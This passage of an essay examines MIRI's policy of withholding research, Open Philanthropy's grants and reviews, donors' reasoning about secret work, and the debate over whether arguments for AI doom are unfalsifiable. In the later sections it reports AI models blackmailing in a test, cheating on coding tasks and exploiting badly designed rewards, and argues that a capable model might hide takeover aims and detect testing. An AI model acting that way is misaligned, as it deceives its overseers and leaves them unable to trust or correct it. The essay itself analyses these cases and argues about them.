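Suppose, for illustration, that a valuable paper of this kind has a 20% chance of pleasing an outside reviewer, which was Soares's estimate for inductive coherence, and that a worthless one has a 5% chance. The reviewer would then be unimpressed by 95% of worthless papers and 80% of valuable ones, so an unimpressed review should raise the odds that a paper is worthless by a factor of only about 1.2. A favourable review should raise the odds that it is valuable by a factor of four.

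Beckstead had invited MIRI to propose a better test, and Open Philanthropy said it saw no compelling alternative beyond what it was already doing, such as long conversations with MIRI's staff and other researchers. In 2016, Soares reasonably hoped that MIRI's mathematical intuitions would become easier to judge as it built a record of solving problems or failing to. In 2018, MIRI made most of that record private, so outsiders could see only the part it chose to publish.

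### Why Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 anyway

Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers. It decided against this mainly because of its doubts about the research. But it thought a case could be made for any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose $500,000 partly to signal its attitude accurately.

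Some of the funder's reasons for giving any money had nothing to do with the papers, such as MIRI's early work on publicising the alignment problem. The funder was also unsure of its verdict on the research. Few people were clearly qualified to assess MIRI's work, and MIRI had studied the problem for many years when hardly anyone else did. If the reviewers were wrong, the research might be very valuable, and few other funders were likely to pay for it.

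Open Philanthropy also said it was unlikely to keep renewing its support two or three years later unless it saw a stronger case that the research was valuable. It expected to reassess MIRI in more depth after two years and to look for a case that was easier to evaluate, impressive results from MIRI's newer work on machine learning, or some other achievement. Other donors could have used the same test, as long as they could see MIRI's results.

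### Logical induction and the 2017 grant

MIRI thought logical induction was more impressive than its older work, but only Christiano and Dewey reviewed it in 2016. Beckstead listed it only as a "secret result" in an email to Soares. MIRI had asked for confidentiality, and there was also no paper to send to the academics. Open Philanthropy said it would remain substantially uncertain about the result until it could study a written version.

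MIRI released the paper in September 2016, and the favourable outside review followed. Open Philanthropy said the reviewer was interested in AI safety and was considered outstanding by both the machine learning community and at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers. It had previously found nobody comparable who was as excited about MIRI's technical research. In 2017 it awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, increasing its support sooner than planned. By then it had also made more AI safety grants, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement.

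If reviewers of good work in this area are usually unimpressed, one very positive review deserves a lot of weight, even after a dozen people had examined the earlier work with mostly modest enthusiasm. It deserves less if a funder keeps asking people until someone likes the work. With the same illustrative chances of 20% and 5%, valuable work would please at least one of eight independent reviewers 83% of the time, and worthless work would do so 34% of the time. Learning that somebody was pleased should then raise the odds that the work is valuable by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 4. Open Philanthropy did not say how many people it had consulted.

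Most of the opinions and arguments from the funder's advisers still left it sceptical of MIRI's research, and it said it wouldn't generally make such a grant to a laboratory because of one review. It had become more confident only that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable, given how different it was from other work on AI safety, and a funder can make a grant for that reason while expecting the research to fail.

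The public could not read the review. A philosopher of science asked Open Philanthropy about its criteria and described the reply in *How effective and efficient is the funding policy*. The foundation said it had based its assessment largely on the reviewer's reasoning but didn't have permission to share that reasoning or the reviewer's name. The philosopher thought a panel of experts should assess such a large grant, since a single reviewer may be biased or miss something. When a commenter pointed out that reviewers are usually anonymous, the philosopher answered that the problem was the missing report.

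This was a reasonable complaint. Outsiders who read in 2016 that a proof had a gap could look for it themselves, but in 2017 they learned only that an impressive person thought highly of the logical induction paper. They did have the paper itself, so a sufficiently able reader could form their own opinion of it. All of this happened before MIRI announced its policy.

### Dewey's view in 2017

Open Philanthropy had promised to write more about its doubts, and Dewey did so in 2017, before the larger grant. He discussed the part of Agent Foundations that MIRI called "highly reliable agent design", which aims for a complete and principled account of how an AI system should reason and make decisions, leaving aside how efficiently it could run.

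Dewey had often found it hard to get clear reasons from conversations with MIRI for thinking its work so important. The best argument he could construct started from the claims that advanced AI will have an enormous impact and that people may be unable to intervene once it is capable enough. If its designers don't understand how such a system should reason, they will probably make many mistakes, and even a minor one could be catastrophic, so they should begin with a satisfying theory of reasoning. Soares called this a decent summary but softened the part about mistakes. He expected most serious flaws to produce a system that didn't work or was obviously misaligned. He was worried about choices that look small early on and are very hard to correct later, like the 1970s decision about how the C programming language stores text, which still causes security flaws.

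Dewey accepted much of the case, including that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfying. But he knew of no complete theory of this kind that had helped anyone fix a real AI system or avoid a problem in one. He also thought that if the work were very promising, more AI researchers would have become strong advocates of it. Because of these doubts, he estimated roughly a 20% chance that a mature version of the theory would significantly help people build aligned AI, assuming they did relatively little other alignment research. He lowered this to about 10% because he thought it was more promising to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of.

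He took seriously the possibility that researchers were ignoring MIRI's work for social reasons, since MIRI stood outside academia and wrote differently from academics. For example, the few philosophers he knew who had studied MIRI's decision theory closely convinced him that it was a significant advance, yet it had few advocates among professional philosophers. But the 2016 reviewers had mostly described the papers thoughtfully and accurately, and some had praised Fallenstein and Kumar's. He would have expected more dismissive and less accurate reviews if they had been reacting mainly to MIRI's style or reputation.

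Dewey thought a 10% chance was enough reason to want some of this research to continue, particularly as few others would fund it. He thought MIRI was about the right size to keep producing evidence about whether the approach would work, and to let other researchers encounter the approach and perhaps become advocates. Both reasons for funding MIRI depended at least partly on outsiders being able to see its research.

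People could still debate the published programme after 2018. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path to Artificial Intelligence Safety*, described it as one of the most controversial and ambitious approaches to AI safety and examined the arguments about its value. Critics of the projects MIRI began in 2017 had only a general description of them.

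### The committee and the larger grants

In February 2019, three months after MIRI announced the policy, Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI another grant, originally $2,112,500 over two years according to MIRI (2019). Open Philanthropy added $540,000 that November. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* explains that the foundation saw the "basic pros and cons" much as it had in earlier write-ups, and that it had set the amount by aggregating a committee's judgments. Open Philanthropy explained the 2020 grant, its largest to MIRI, in almost the same words.

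| Grant | Amount | What Open Philanthropy published about the research |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | A long assessment and reviews of three papers |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 over three years | A short account of one favourable review |
| 2018 | $150,000 | Nothing, as the money was to help programmers move into AI safety |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 over two years | A reference to earlier write-ups |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 over two years | A reference to earlier write-ups |

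These grants add up to about $14.8 million, about 70% of which came after the policy. MIRI (2020) reported that $1.46 million of the last grant came through Open Philanthropy's partnership with Ben Delo, a co-founder of a cryptocurrency exchange. Open Philanthropy later dropped the partnership, and other funders provided that share. The last grant and the rest of the 2019 grant would give MIRI $4.38 million a year, or roughly 60% of its predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021.

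Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes a committee of foundation staff and outside advisers who knew the organisations concerned. The members read material the organisations had submitted and met to discuss it. Each member then voted on how to divide a fixed budget among the grantees, with the option of saving some for later, and the foundation averaged the votes.

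The size of a grant is hard to interpret when it is an average of committee members' votes. A five-member committee would give an organisation $3 million if all five voted for that amount, but also if four voted for $1 million and the fifth voted for $11 million. Open Philanthropy avoided majority and consensus decisions to leave room for individual judgement, which is sensible for a funder willing to take risks. But as a result, even a large grant doesn't show that most of the committee thought highly of the research.

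MIRI presumably gave the committee something to read, but Open Philanthropy did not say what it was or whether it covered any withheld results. MIRI may have briefed some members in confidence, as it had briefed Dewey and Christiano on logical induction. The members may also have relied on MIRI's own summary of its progress, or on what they already thought of its staff. If they had studied the technical work, the grants would be evidence that some informed outsiders found it promising, but the evidence would be much weaker if they had seen only a summary.

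Open Philanthropy had set up the committee partly because it struggled to understand its grantees well enough to oversee them properly. It admitted that it wasn't vetting them as thoroughly as it would have liked, and it believed that individual donors sometimes overestimated how deeply it had investigated these organisations. A donor who took the 2020 grant as a sign that experts had examined MIRI's secret research would have been making this kind of mistake.

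Open Philanthropy had also said that after two to three years it would probably need a stronger case for MIRI's research, and the 2019 grant came within that period. The favourable review of logical induction may have been enough. Perhaps the committee was also encouraged by the newer projects, or was more interested in MIRI's other contributions. The published explanation doesn't settle this, and donors could no longer examine most of MIRI's new research to judge for themselves.

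### How much of the change was due to MIRI's policy

Open Philanthropy decided to explain less about its grants long before MIRI decided to publish less of its research. In *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* (2016), Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the foundation, announced that it had stopped writing in detail about every grant. He had spent more than 70 hours on two posts about the risks of AI, and they still gave only a broad outline of the foundation's thinking. The foundation got few helpful criticisms from general readers and relied on people who knew the subject. Karnofsky also worried about being misinterpreted, because some people saw those who work on AI risk as alarmist and others as obsessed with technology.

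The committee's explanations were just as brief for a group that intended to work in the open. Ought, a nonprofit, studied how to combine the work of people and machine learning systems so that the result stays aligned with human interests. When Open Philanthropy first funded it in 2018, Ought planned to post its results, code and progress online. Dewey explained the case for that grant in some detail, listed questions for later and planned to review Ought's published work each year. But the explanation in Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2020)*, for a grant of about $1.6 million, has the same stock sentence about pros and cons and the committee's aggregated judgments. Open Philanthropy used that sentence again for $7.5 million in grants to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which does community work.

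So MIRI's policy probably didn't cause the short explanations, although it may have made a longer one harder to write. Someone who found the Ought explanation too short could look for Ought's posts and code, and someone dissatisfied with the 2017 explanation could read the logical induction paper. Because of the policy, outsiders had no such material to consult for most of what MIRI was doing in 2020.

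The grants are also some evidence against one drawback Soares had expected, that raising money would be harder. Open Philanthropy, MIRI's largest institutional funder, was evidently willing to pay for research the public couldn't see. Its support for MIRI rose from $1.4 million in 2018 to about $2.31 million in 2019, and then to $4.38 million a year. That support might have risen further if MIRI had published more, and other donors may have reacted differently.

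Within a year of receiving the 2020 grant, MIRI reported that its main project had largely failed. Open Philanthropy had always thought the research would probably not succeed, so the failure doesn't make the grant a mistake. A review like the one in 2016, which found the gaps in the proof about delayed outcomes, might have found the problem earlier. Or the reviewers might have been as unsure as they were in 2016 about whether the work mattered. If the committee arranged such a review in private, neither the committee nor MIRI has published the result.

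## What can be inferred from research nobody outside has seen

Individual donors to MIRI, who had no committee of advisers or private briefings, could turn to Larks, a donor writing under that name who reviewed AI safety charities every year from 2016. He compared what each group had published with its budget. MIRI announced its nondisclosure policy a month before his 2018 review, and he found it "very awkward to deal with".

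### The donor's dilemma

Larks accepted that some safety research is too dangerous to publish. But a donor who can't read the research can't tell whether it is good, or whether anyone is doing it. Charlatans will take advantage of donors who fund anyone claiming to do important secret work, but donors who refuse to fund secret work give researchers a financial reason to reveal things that should stay hidden.

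This pressure is strongest for a group that depends on small donors. MIRI mostly avoided it because Open Philanthropy kept making large grants after the policy began.

Larks listed several other reasons why a group might publish nothing: it might have failed to produce anything publishable, its staff might enjoy believing they have exciting secrets, or they might be doing something bad and want to hide it. In his 2019 review he acknowledged that MIRI's researchers seemed intelligent, which suggested that they at least thought their work was important. But he added that talented, reclusive teams have often spent years on pointless work.

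Self-deception is the most worrying of these explanations, because it requires no dishonesty. A researcher who thinks an idea could speed up AI must also think the idea works, so people who overrate their ideas tend to overrate the danger too. Larks knew of a case from 2010 in which MIRI decided not to publish something for similar reasons. As far as he knew, MIRI never released it, and he wondered whether everyone had forgotten about it.

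He also worried that hiding the best work would make the field look unproductive and discourage newcomers. A commenter teased him for complaining in successive paragraphs that MIRI might have no good research and that it was hiding its best research, but a donor who doesn't know which is true has to allow for both.

Larks had been a summer fellow at MIRI, had friends on its staff and had donated for many years because he thought its work was groundbreaking and hard to replace. He also said that MIRI had been very generous with its time in helping him understand what it was doing. Even so, he decided in 2018 that he could not donate "in good faith" while MIRI disclosed so little, and he noted that it already had a large budget and large reserves. He planned to give to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at UC Berkeley and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute instead. He came to the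 same conclusion about MIRI in 2019.

Neither decision was a judgment of the hidden research. Larks thought that new organisations should get their money from people who know them well, and that they could turn to a wider pool of less expert donors as their quality became easier to verify. He compared this to a start-up going public. MIRI was 18 years old, yet ordinary donors had less evidence of its quality each year, even if the research was excellent.

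### How much silence reveals

An example shows what an outsider can learn from a group's silence. Suppose 30 of 100 research groups have substantial results and the other 70 have none. Those 70 have nothing to publish, so all of them are silent.

In a hypothetical field of 100 research groups, 30 have substantial results and 70 don't. If the groups are open by default, perhaps 10% of those with results leave them unpublished, because they are busy or the results are hard to write up. Then 3 silent groups have results and 70 don't, so the chance that a silent group has results is 3 in 73, or about 4%. If the groups are closed by default, perhaps 90% of those with results leave them unpublished. Then 27 silent groups have results and 70 don't, so the chance is 27 in 97, or about 28%.

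In general, if $R$ means that a group has substantial results and $S$ means that it publishes none,

$$P(R\mid S)=\frac{P(R)\,P(S\mid R)}{P(R)\,P(S\mid R)+1-P(R)}.$$

An outsider who was initially 30% confident in the results would therefore lose almost all of that confidence if an open group stayed silent, but very little if a closed group did. Because MIRI's silence lowers confidence only slightly, critics could not treat it as a sign of failure, nor could supporters treat it as a sign of success. The outsider's view would still depend mostly on the group's older papers, the people involved and the abstract case for the research.

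How much an outsider can infer from silence depends on how strictly an organization applies its nondisclosure rule. MIRI's policy allowed exceptions, so an outsider might expect MIRI to find a safe way to publish half of its substantial results. If that outsider initially saw a 30% chance that MIRI had a substantial result, silence would lower the estimate to about 18%.

A long silence is a little more informative than a short one. If a closed group decided each year whether to publish, with a 90% chance of saying nothing each time, five silent years would reduce the belief to about 20%. The real drop would be smaller, because a result that was too dangerous to publish one year is probably still too dangerous the next.

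A group's decision to keep its research private by default might also be evidence of whether it has substantial results. If groups with such results were twice as likely to adopt this policy as groups without them, the announcement should raise a reader's estimate that the group has them from 30% to about 46%. If they were half as likely, the estimate should fall to about 18%. A supporter could argue that people with powerful ideas have more to hide, and a sceptic that people with no results have more reason to want privacy.

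One of Larks's commenters defended MIRI by pointing out that it had been cautious long before 2018. It had spent almost six months deciding whether to release logical induction, a real result. This is good evidence that MIRI did not invent its caution to cover up a lack of progress. It doesn't rule out self-deception, because machine learning researchers turned out to have no use for logical induction, and excessive caution would also lead to months of worry about a harmless theorem.

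### What MIRI's own reports added

MIRI still described its progress in general terms every year. Larks gave little weight to its statement that 2019 had gone more slowly than expected. He thought differences in how organisations rate their own progress mostly reflect how optimistic they are or how hard they are selling themselves. The commenter replied that a cheerful report would have been more worrying, and that a somewhat negative one didn't look like an attempt to manipulate donors.

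Larks was right that such reports are a poor way to compare MIRI with other charities. But the commenter also had a point, because an organisation has little to gain from exaggerating its disappointments. This matters most for MIRI's 2020 statement that its main project had "largely failed". Suppose a closed group with substantial results would say this 5% of the time, and one without them 50% of the time. The statement should then lower the belief that the group has substantial results from 28% to about 4%, which is as far as an open group's silence would have lowered it. These figures are illustrative and ignore the possibility that a failed project produced something valuable.

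The commenter had feared being "unpleasantly blindsided" after several years by the news that MIRI had gradually come to see its research as doomed. MIRI shared that news about a year after the comment, but the policy did not require it to.

### Replies to Larks

The same commenter didn't think outsiders had checked MIRI's work much more when it was open. Most people in universities and industry had no interest in it. A few people on LessWrong, including Paul Christiano and Wei Dai, engaged with it but mostly said they didn't see why it would work. MIRI had once prepared many formal papers for a conference in Puerto Rico, in case a field suddenly sprang up around them, but the commenter recalled that hardly anyone read or built on them.

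One reply pointed to Open Philanthropy's evaluation and its later grant. The commenter agreed, and for this reason wanted MIRI to write up at least a few clear results over the following years. The evaluation is a strong counterexample, because a reviewer found gaps in a proof. A paper needs very few readers for one of them to find a mistake. Researchers may also be more careful when they know a stranger could check their work, even if none ever does.

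The commenter had never relied on outside experts, though. The commenter had supported MIRI because its general view of AI seemed sensible, and had found most of its papers confusing until *Embedded Agency* explained what they were for. The commenter cared most about whether MIRI's leaders thought clearly. A donor who reasons like this loses little when the technical work becomes private, as long as the leaders keep explaining their views in public. But leaders can judge well which problems matter and still pursue a solution that doesn't work. The commenter had mixed feelings about the policy and thought the secrecy was bad for public debate.

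A researcher whose work MIRI funded replied differently. This researcher thought it was fair to judge an organisation only by its public output, but didn't think a closed policy should therefore disqualify it. Donors can treat private research like management costs. They would prefer to spend less on it, but what matters is how much good the whole budget does.

A practical rule for donors is to count research that nobody outside can see as worth nothing, which lets them support a closed group without trusting that its private work is valuable. If half of a group's budget pays for such research, a donor should support the group only if its visible research is more than twice as valuable, per dollar spent on it, as the alternative. In 2019 MIRI could point to a paper on inner alignment by Evan Hubinger and others, which Larks called excellent. But MIRI spent $6 million that year, while CHAI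 spent $2 million and published a great deal. The rule assumes that the private work does no harm, and a donor who distrusted MIRI's judgement or its security might count that work as a risk.

Donors who treat private research as worthless also bring back Larks's dilemma, because they give a group a reason to move people from important private work to less important work that donors can see. They could avoid this by giving the private research some credit, but they would have to guess how much.

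### The 2025 fundraiser

In late 2025 MIRI ran its first fundraiser in six years, aiming to raise $6 million. A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum asked for a concrete list of what MIRI had produced and spent over the last several years. The reader understood that MIRI had withheld most of its work as hazardous, and thought this might be reasonable for an organisation that relies on large private donors but was a poor way to raise money from the public. If some projects were too dangerous to describe, MIRI could still say how many hours they had taken, what kind they were and whether they were still going.

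A MIRI employee replied that people might be overestimating how much of the silence was due to danger. MIRI had made its research closed by default years earlier because of danger, "but that's not why" it didn't publish exhaustive lists of its outputs and budget. It published some lists and, in some years, some budget figures. It mainly wanted the freedom to try many unusual things, each with a small chance of success, without having to justify every one. The employee said that donors who wanted to buy a specific, known product should send MIRI less money.

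This is a legitimate way to run a charity, and the employee was open about it. It also means that an outsider who assumed a gap in MIRI's list of outputs concealed something dangerous could easily be wrong, because MIRI might not have wanted to account for the project. A group with two independent reasons for saying little is even harder to interpret than the closed group in the example.

The reader wasn't satisfied, and pointed out that other charities with varied and changing projects still answer such questions. The reader asked which projects had been great successes, how MIRI knew, and which failures had been reasonable bets. The employee, now giving a personal opinion, called Agent Foundations and a recent book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares clear successes, and said the research push of 2020 and 2021 had been "absolutely the right bet" but had produced essentially nothing.

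To judge whether it was a good bet despite the outcome, an outsider would need to know what the idea was, what chance of success MIRI gave it at the time and why. The employee also said that MIRI's staff seemed fairly well calibrated about their projects' chances, meaning that if they gave ten projects a 20% chance, about two would succeed. Outsiders could check this against a list of past forecasts and outcomes, but the employee didn't provide one. The employee admitted that the lessons on offer might feel "sort of useless", and couldn't suggest comparisons that would help an outsider predict how MIRI's next projects would go.

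### Four conditions that critics run together

Critics of secret research and critics of arguments about AI risk often call what they object to "unfalsifiable". Strictly, a claim is unfalsifiable if no possible observation would count against it. For example, "AI will be dangerous unless it turns out to be safe" is unfalsifiable because it fits every possible outcome.

A claim is untested if people could check it now but nobody has. The proof about delayed outcomes was untested until Open Philanthropy's reviewer read it. A claim is untestable for now if the means of checking it don't exist, as with claims about the far side of the Moon before spacecraft existed. A claim may also rest on observations that someone has made but outsiders can't examine, like the statement by Anthropic and OpenAI that they have found weaknesses in widely used cryptography.

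Claims that are unfalsifiable, untested, untestable for now, or based on hidden evidence call for different responses. Whoever makes an unfalsifiable claim needs to restate it so that it rules something out. Somebody should check an untested claim. When a claim is untestable for now, people can look for a smaller test or decide how to act without one. Disclosure would solve only the problem of hidden evidence, and a claim can have more than one of these problems.

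| Claim | What would count against it | Its condition |
|---|---|---|
| "Our private research is promising" | Years of work that lead nowhere | Rests on evidence others cannot see |
| "Alignment is very hard" | AI far more capable than people that stays safe without much special effort | Untestable for now in its strongest form |
| "Publishing this would be dangerous" | Someone else publishes the idea and no harm follows | Untested, and rests on evidence others cannot see |

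MIRI called its private research promising. That claim was falsifiable, since Soares eventually gave up on the main project, but "promising" is vague. A promising project may have only a 10% chance of success, so one failure is only weak evidence against the claim. Soares's hope in 2019 for exciting results "reasonably soon" was more informative, because a lack of such results would count against it. It would have been more informative still with a date and a description of the expected results.

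"Alignment is very hard" covers several claims. One is that developers struggle to make today's systems behave as intended, which anyone with access to those systems can test. Another is that people will probably fail to control AI much more capable than themselves, which nobody can test directly until such AI exists. That test would be dangerous and might come too late to be useful, but it means the second claim is falsifiable. The second claim also doesn't depend mainly on secret evidence. MIRI has published many arguments for it, and MIRI's own failed research is only a small part of the case.

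When research is withheld, the hardest claim for outsiders to check is that publishing it would be dangerous. Publishing would test the claim directly, but MIRI could not undo the publication if the claim were true. While MIRI keeps the idea private, nobody outside can examine the reasoning, and the absence of harm doesn't show that publishing would be safe or dangerous. The claim can still turn out to be wrong if someone else publishes the same idea, as happened with the supposedly hazardous ideas that Beren described. But outsiders who had never seen MIRI's idea wouldn't know that the claim had been tested, so only the people keeping the secret could report the result.

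### The charge of unfalsifiability

The strongest version of this charge is about arguments that MIRI's leaders have published. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI trained by methods like today's will end up with strange preferences that nobody intended, and that once it is more powerful than people, it will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. They compare training to evolution, which shaped people to seek food that helped them survive but also led them to love ice cream.

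Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that Yudkowsky and Soares's book offers parables in place of evidence. They admit that it would be unreasonable to demand to see an unfriendly superintelligence, but they call the theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it predicts nothing about the systems that come before superintelligence. They also complain that Yudkowsky and Soares failed to foresee today's language models and then said that each new development had always been compatible with their theory. They think this is closer to theology than to science.

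The three run Mechanize, an AI company, and begin by mentioning critics who say their work will destroy the world. They therefore have a stake in the answer, although readers can check their argument.

The book's online supplement offers evidence from existing systems. Its examples include an AI model resorting to blackmail in a test, a model regularly cheating on coding tasks, and the chatbot Grok praising Hitler. Yudkowsky and Soares say that such cases are just what one would expect if AI has alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are all distinctly human. They think the theory would most naturally predict that AI plots to kill everyone, and they point out that the millions of people who use AI every day rarely, if ever, catch it doing so.

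These objections are hard to reconcile. If the good behaviour of today's AI counts against the theory, as Barnett and colleagues think, then the theory is falsifiable. They could answer that the theory makes predictions but its defenders won't accept the results. That is a better objection, because it is about whether Yudkowsky and Soares have said in advance what would change their minds.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has made a broader version of the charge, which *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks down into numbered premises. Andreessen holds that claims without testable hypotheses are religious speculation and that extraordinary claims need extraordinary proof. He also thinks the arguments that AI could cause extinction contradict themselves, because they require an AI that can destroy the world but is so limited that a bug or a blindly followed rule could derail it. He concludes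 that these arguments are unfounded speculation. In this reconstruction, the premise that they are unfalsifiable is only implicit, so it needs more support than it gets. The alleged contradiction isn't convincing either, because a system can be extremely good at pursuing a goal that its designers specified badly.

### The best replies

In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, S.K. responds to that essay almost line by line. The most important reply is that no known AI could yet survive without people or take over from them. A model that aimed to take over would gain nothing by trying, so it would behave well for now. Models may also detect when someone is testing them. Friendly behaviour is therefore weak evidence about what a much more capable system would do.

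Outsiders can't learn much from the silence of the closed research group in the example, because it would be silent whatever it found. Good behaviour from an AI is similarly weak evidence if the AI would almost always behave well whether or not it was safe. Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that today's training methods produce AI that would turn on people if it could. If such AI would still behave well 95% of the time at present, and safe AI would always behave well, then seeing good behaviour should lower that belief only from 50% to about 49%.

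Barnett and colleagues anticipate this reply. They say the same reasoning would make people suspect a coworker who brings in home-made cookies, since a poisoner would also bring cookies. People reasonably ignore that possibility unless they have specific evidence of a plot, but they can do so because they know a lot about coworkers and cookies, and office poisonings are extremely rare. Nobody has that kind of experience with AI that could overpower its makers.

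However, if today's good behaviour is little evidence against the theory, as S.K. replies, it is also little evidence for it, and the belief stays where it started. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks by misaligned* accepts that the arguments for a likely catastrophe are unfalsifiable and have little empirical support, but adds that "This does not mean they're wrong". On this view, how likely someone thinks a catastrophe is depends largely on their starting assumptions and on how much they trust theory compared with observation. "Untestable for now" would be more accurate than "unfalsifiable". The conclusion is sensible, but it is harder to reconcile with the book's title, which expresses no doubt.

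A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay defended the use of logical arguments. The commenter argued that if a person can think of a way for an AI to deceive its trainers, a more capable AI may think of it too, and that this is reason enough for concern before anyone has seen it happen. This is a good argument for taking the risk seriously, but it shows only that the deception is possible, not that it is likely, let alone nearly certain.

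Defenders of MIRI also say that its predictions are coming true. The employee in the fundraiser discussion mentioned deception, hacking and unintended drives. Another commenter under the essay replied that some of these failures were well known before MIRI started writing about them. In a 1998 paper, researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles. Later, other researchers rewarded a Lego robot for staying on a track, and it shuttled back and forth along a straight section. People with very different views about extinction could have predicted that AI would keep exploiting badly designed rewards, so these failures are poor evidence for the more extreme theory.

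In an earlier forum debate about MIRI, one participant argued that a prediction can only be tested against a rival. People who expect AI to kill everyone have made many predictions that conflict with those of people who thought powerful AI was centuries away, but few that conflict with those of people who also expect powerful AI but think it will be safe. By the same reasoning, the optimists' theory is just as hard to test against the pessimists'. Someone objected that falsifiability usually just means that a claim rules something out. "The sky is green" and "the sky is not green" both do, but "the sky may or may not be green" doesn't.

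Yudkowsky and Soares's theory rules out AI built with today's methods that could kill everyone but doesn't. Neither their theory nor the optimists' can be decisively tested until AI that capable exists. But the optimists also expect AI to become steadily safer as developers find and fix problems, and Barnett and colleagues cite the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-5 as evidence. A series of more capable models that were harder to control would count against the optimists. It is less clear what result from the next few years would count against Yudkowsky and Soares.

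MIRI answers that the outcome is easier to predict than the steps leading to it. The employee compared this to playing chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any person. People know it will win even though they can't predict its moves. The comparison shows that such predictions are possible, but people are confident about Stockfish because it has repeatedly beaten strong players, and superintelligent AI has no such record.

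### Whether the withheld research matters here

Secret research plays no part in this dispute. Barnett and colleagues criticise a published book and never mention MIRI's policy, and S.K. doesn't appeal to private results in reply. Andreessen doesn't mention private results either, at least in the account of his argument in *Why They Disagree*. Critics could make the same objections to an organisation that had published all its work.

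Releasing the projects that MIRI began in 2017 would probably not do much to settle the dispute about what kind of AI gradient descent produces, because MIRI was looking for an alternative to gradient descent. A full account of why the projects failed might reveal an obstacle that other approaches would also face, which would give some support to the claim that alignment is hard. But it would not show what preferences a language model will have when it becomes more capable.

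Yudkowsky and Soares could answer the charge without revealing anything dangerous. They would need to say how the next few generations of AI should behave if their view is correct, and what behaviour would lead them to think it was wrong. For example, they could predict how often models will break rules when they believe nobody is watching, and whether this will become more common as models improve. The test would be hard to design, because a model might detect that it was being tested, but the forecast would not help anyone build a more powerful system.

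## Why academics came to see the field as closed

Until recently, most academics wrote off alignment research as "very fringe", according to David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal. Naomi Saphra, who studies interpretability at Harvard, compared their suspicion to what people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion. The journalist Celia Ford quoted both in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published in December 2025. (Transformer covers the politics of AI, and its main funder is Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy.)

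Secrecy like MIRI's explains at most part of the field's reputation for being closed. An academic who calls the field closed could be referring to at least five different problems, and MIRI could have fixed only one of them just by publishing its results.

| What is closed | How it puts academics off | Would it help if MIRI published its withheld results? |
|---|---|---|
| Results | They have nothing to test, cite or build on | Yes |
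| Venues | They never see the work, or don't trust it | Only if MIRI published where academics read |
| Vocabulary | They can't tell what a claim means without a lot of background reading | No |
| Funding and hiring | They doubt that insiders will criticise each other | A little, because outsiders could then do it |
| Company publications | They suspect that they see only the flattering results | No |

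### Withheld results

Most machine learning researchers expect each other to share at least an outline of their methods. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed researchers who had published at two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. They contacted 3,030 in autumn 2019, about ten months after MIRI announced its policy, and 524 answered. Of those asked, 84% thought researchers must share a high-level description of their methods every time. Only 22% thought they must always share the trained model.

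Soares had described the themes of MIRI's 2017 projects but not their methods, so MIRI did not meet even the most widely accepted of these standards. However, the respondents may have been thinking of published research, and might not have minded a group that said little about unfinished work.

They weren't against caution either. Fifty-nine percent agreed that institutions should discuss the ethics of publishing before releasing work that might do harm, and support was higher among those who knew more about AI safety. OpenAI was also among the companies they trusted most to develop AI in the public interest, although it was still holding back the largest version of GPT-2. Nobody had asked the same question before GPT-2, so trust in OpenAI might have fallen from a higher level. But it seems that a company could withhold work, explain why, release it in stages and still be trusted.

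A nondisclosure rule like MIRI's is harder for academics to accept because their careers depend on building on other people's publications. A doctoral student can't cite or extend an undisclosed theorem.

Nondisclosure mattered only to academics who knew the results existed and wanted to see them. There were probably few, since machine learning researchers had no use for logical induction even after MIRI published it. But those few were also the academics most likely to have checked the work.

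### Venues that academics don't read

Much alignment research is public but appears on forums instead of at conferences. In *Publish or perish*, Krueger (2023) gave a "stylized recounting" of conversations in which he urged safety researchers outside academia to write for machine learning conferences. They told him everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. When he pointed out that strangers might have useful expertise, they said they didn't know how to write such papers. When he suggested learning or hiring someone, they said they were too busy and nobody wanted to. He concluded that funders should make funding conditional on work that outsiders can read.

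This is one person's summary of a few conversations, written to make a point. Still, the reasons he reports do not include a concern that publishing would be dangerous.

Krueger also suggested, in what he called a cynical view, that not publishing builds a "moat", because newcomers have to approach the existing researchers and nobody more skilled turns up to refute the work or do it better. Commenters objected that anyone can read a forum post for free, whereas many journals charge. One thought that posting on a forum leaves researchers more exposed, because academics can take their ideas without giving much credit. Krueger replied that the researchers' behaviour created a moat, but that he wasn't necessarily accusing anyone of building it on purpose.

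The commenters were right about forum posts, but outsiders did face a barrier to MIRI's private projects. Anyone who wanted to know the details had to contact MIRI or join it.

Academics who follow a link to a forum may not get much out of it. One commenter had shown forum articles to people in machine learning. Some had never heard of the author and assumed there was a reason for that. Others said the article had so little connection to code or mathematics that they couldn't call it wrong. The problem here was the writing, though the complaint resembles the charge of unfalsifiability. Another commenter, who had moved from academia to mainstream machine learning research, often found LessWrong posts harder to understand than academic papers and had heard the same from others.

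The forums' reputation adds to the problem. LessWrong also hosts posts about transhumanism and the site itself, and some of its users have confidently made claims about AI that they couldn't support. According to Transformer, Krueger wrote on LessWrong that such claims lead some established researchers to place its users on the peak of "mount stupid", where people know very little but are very confident.

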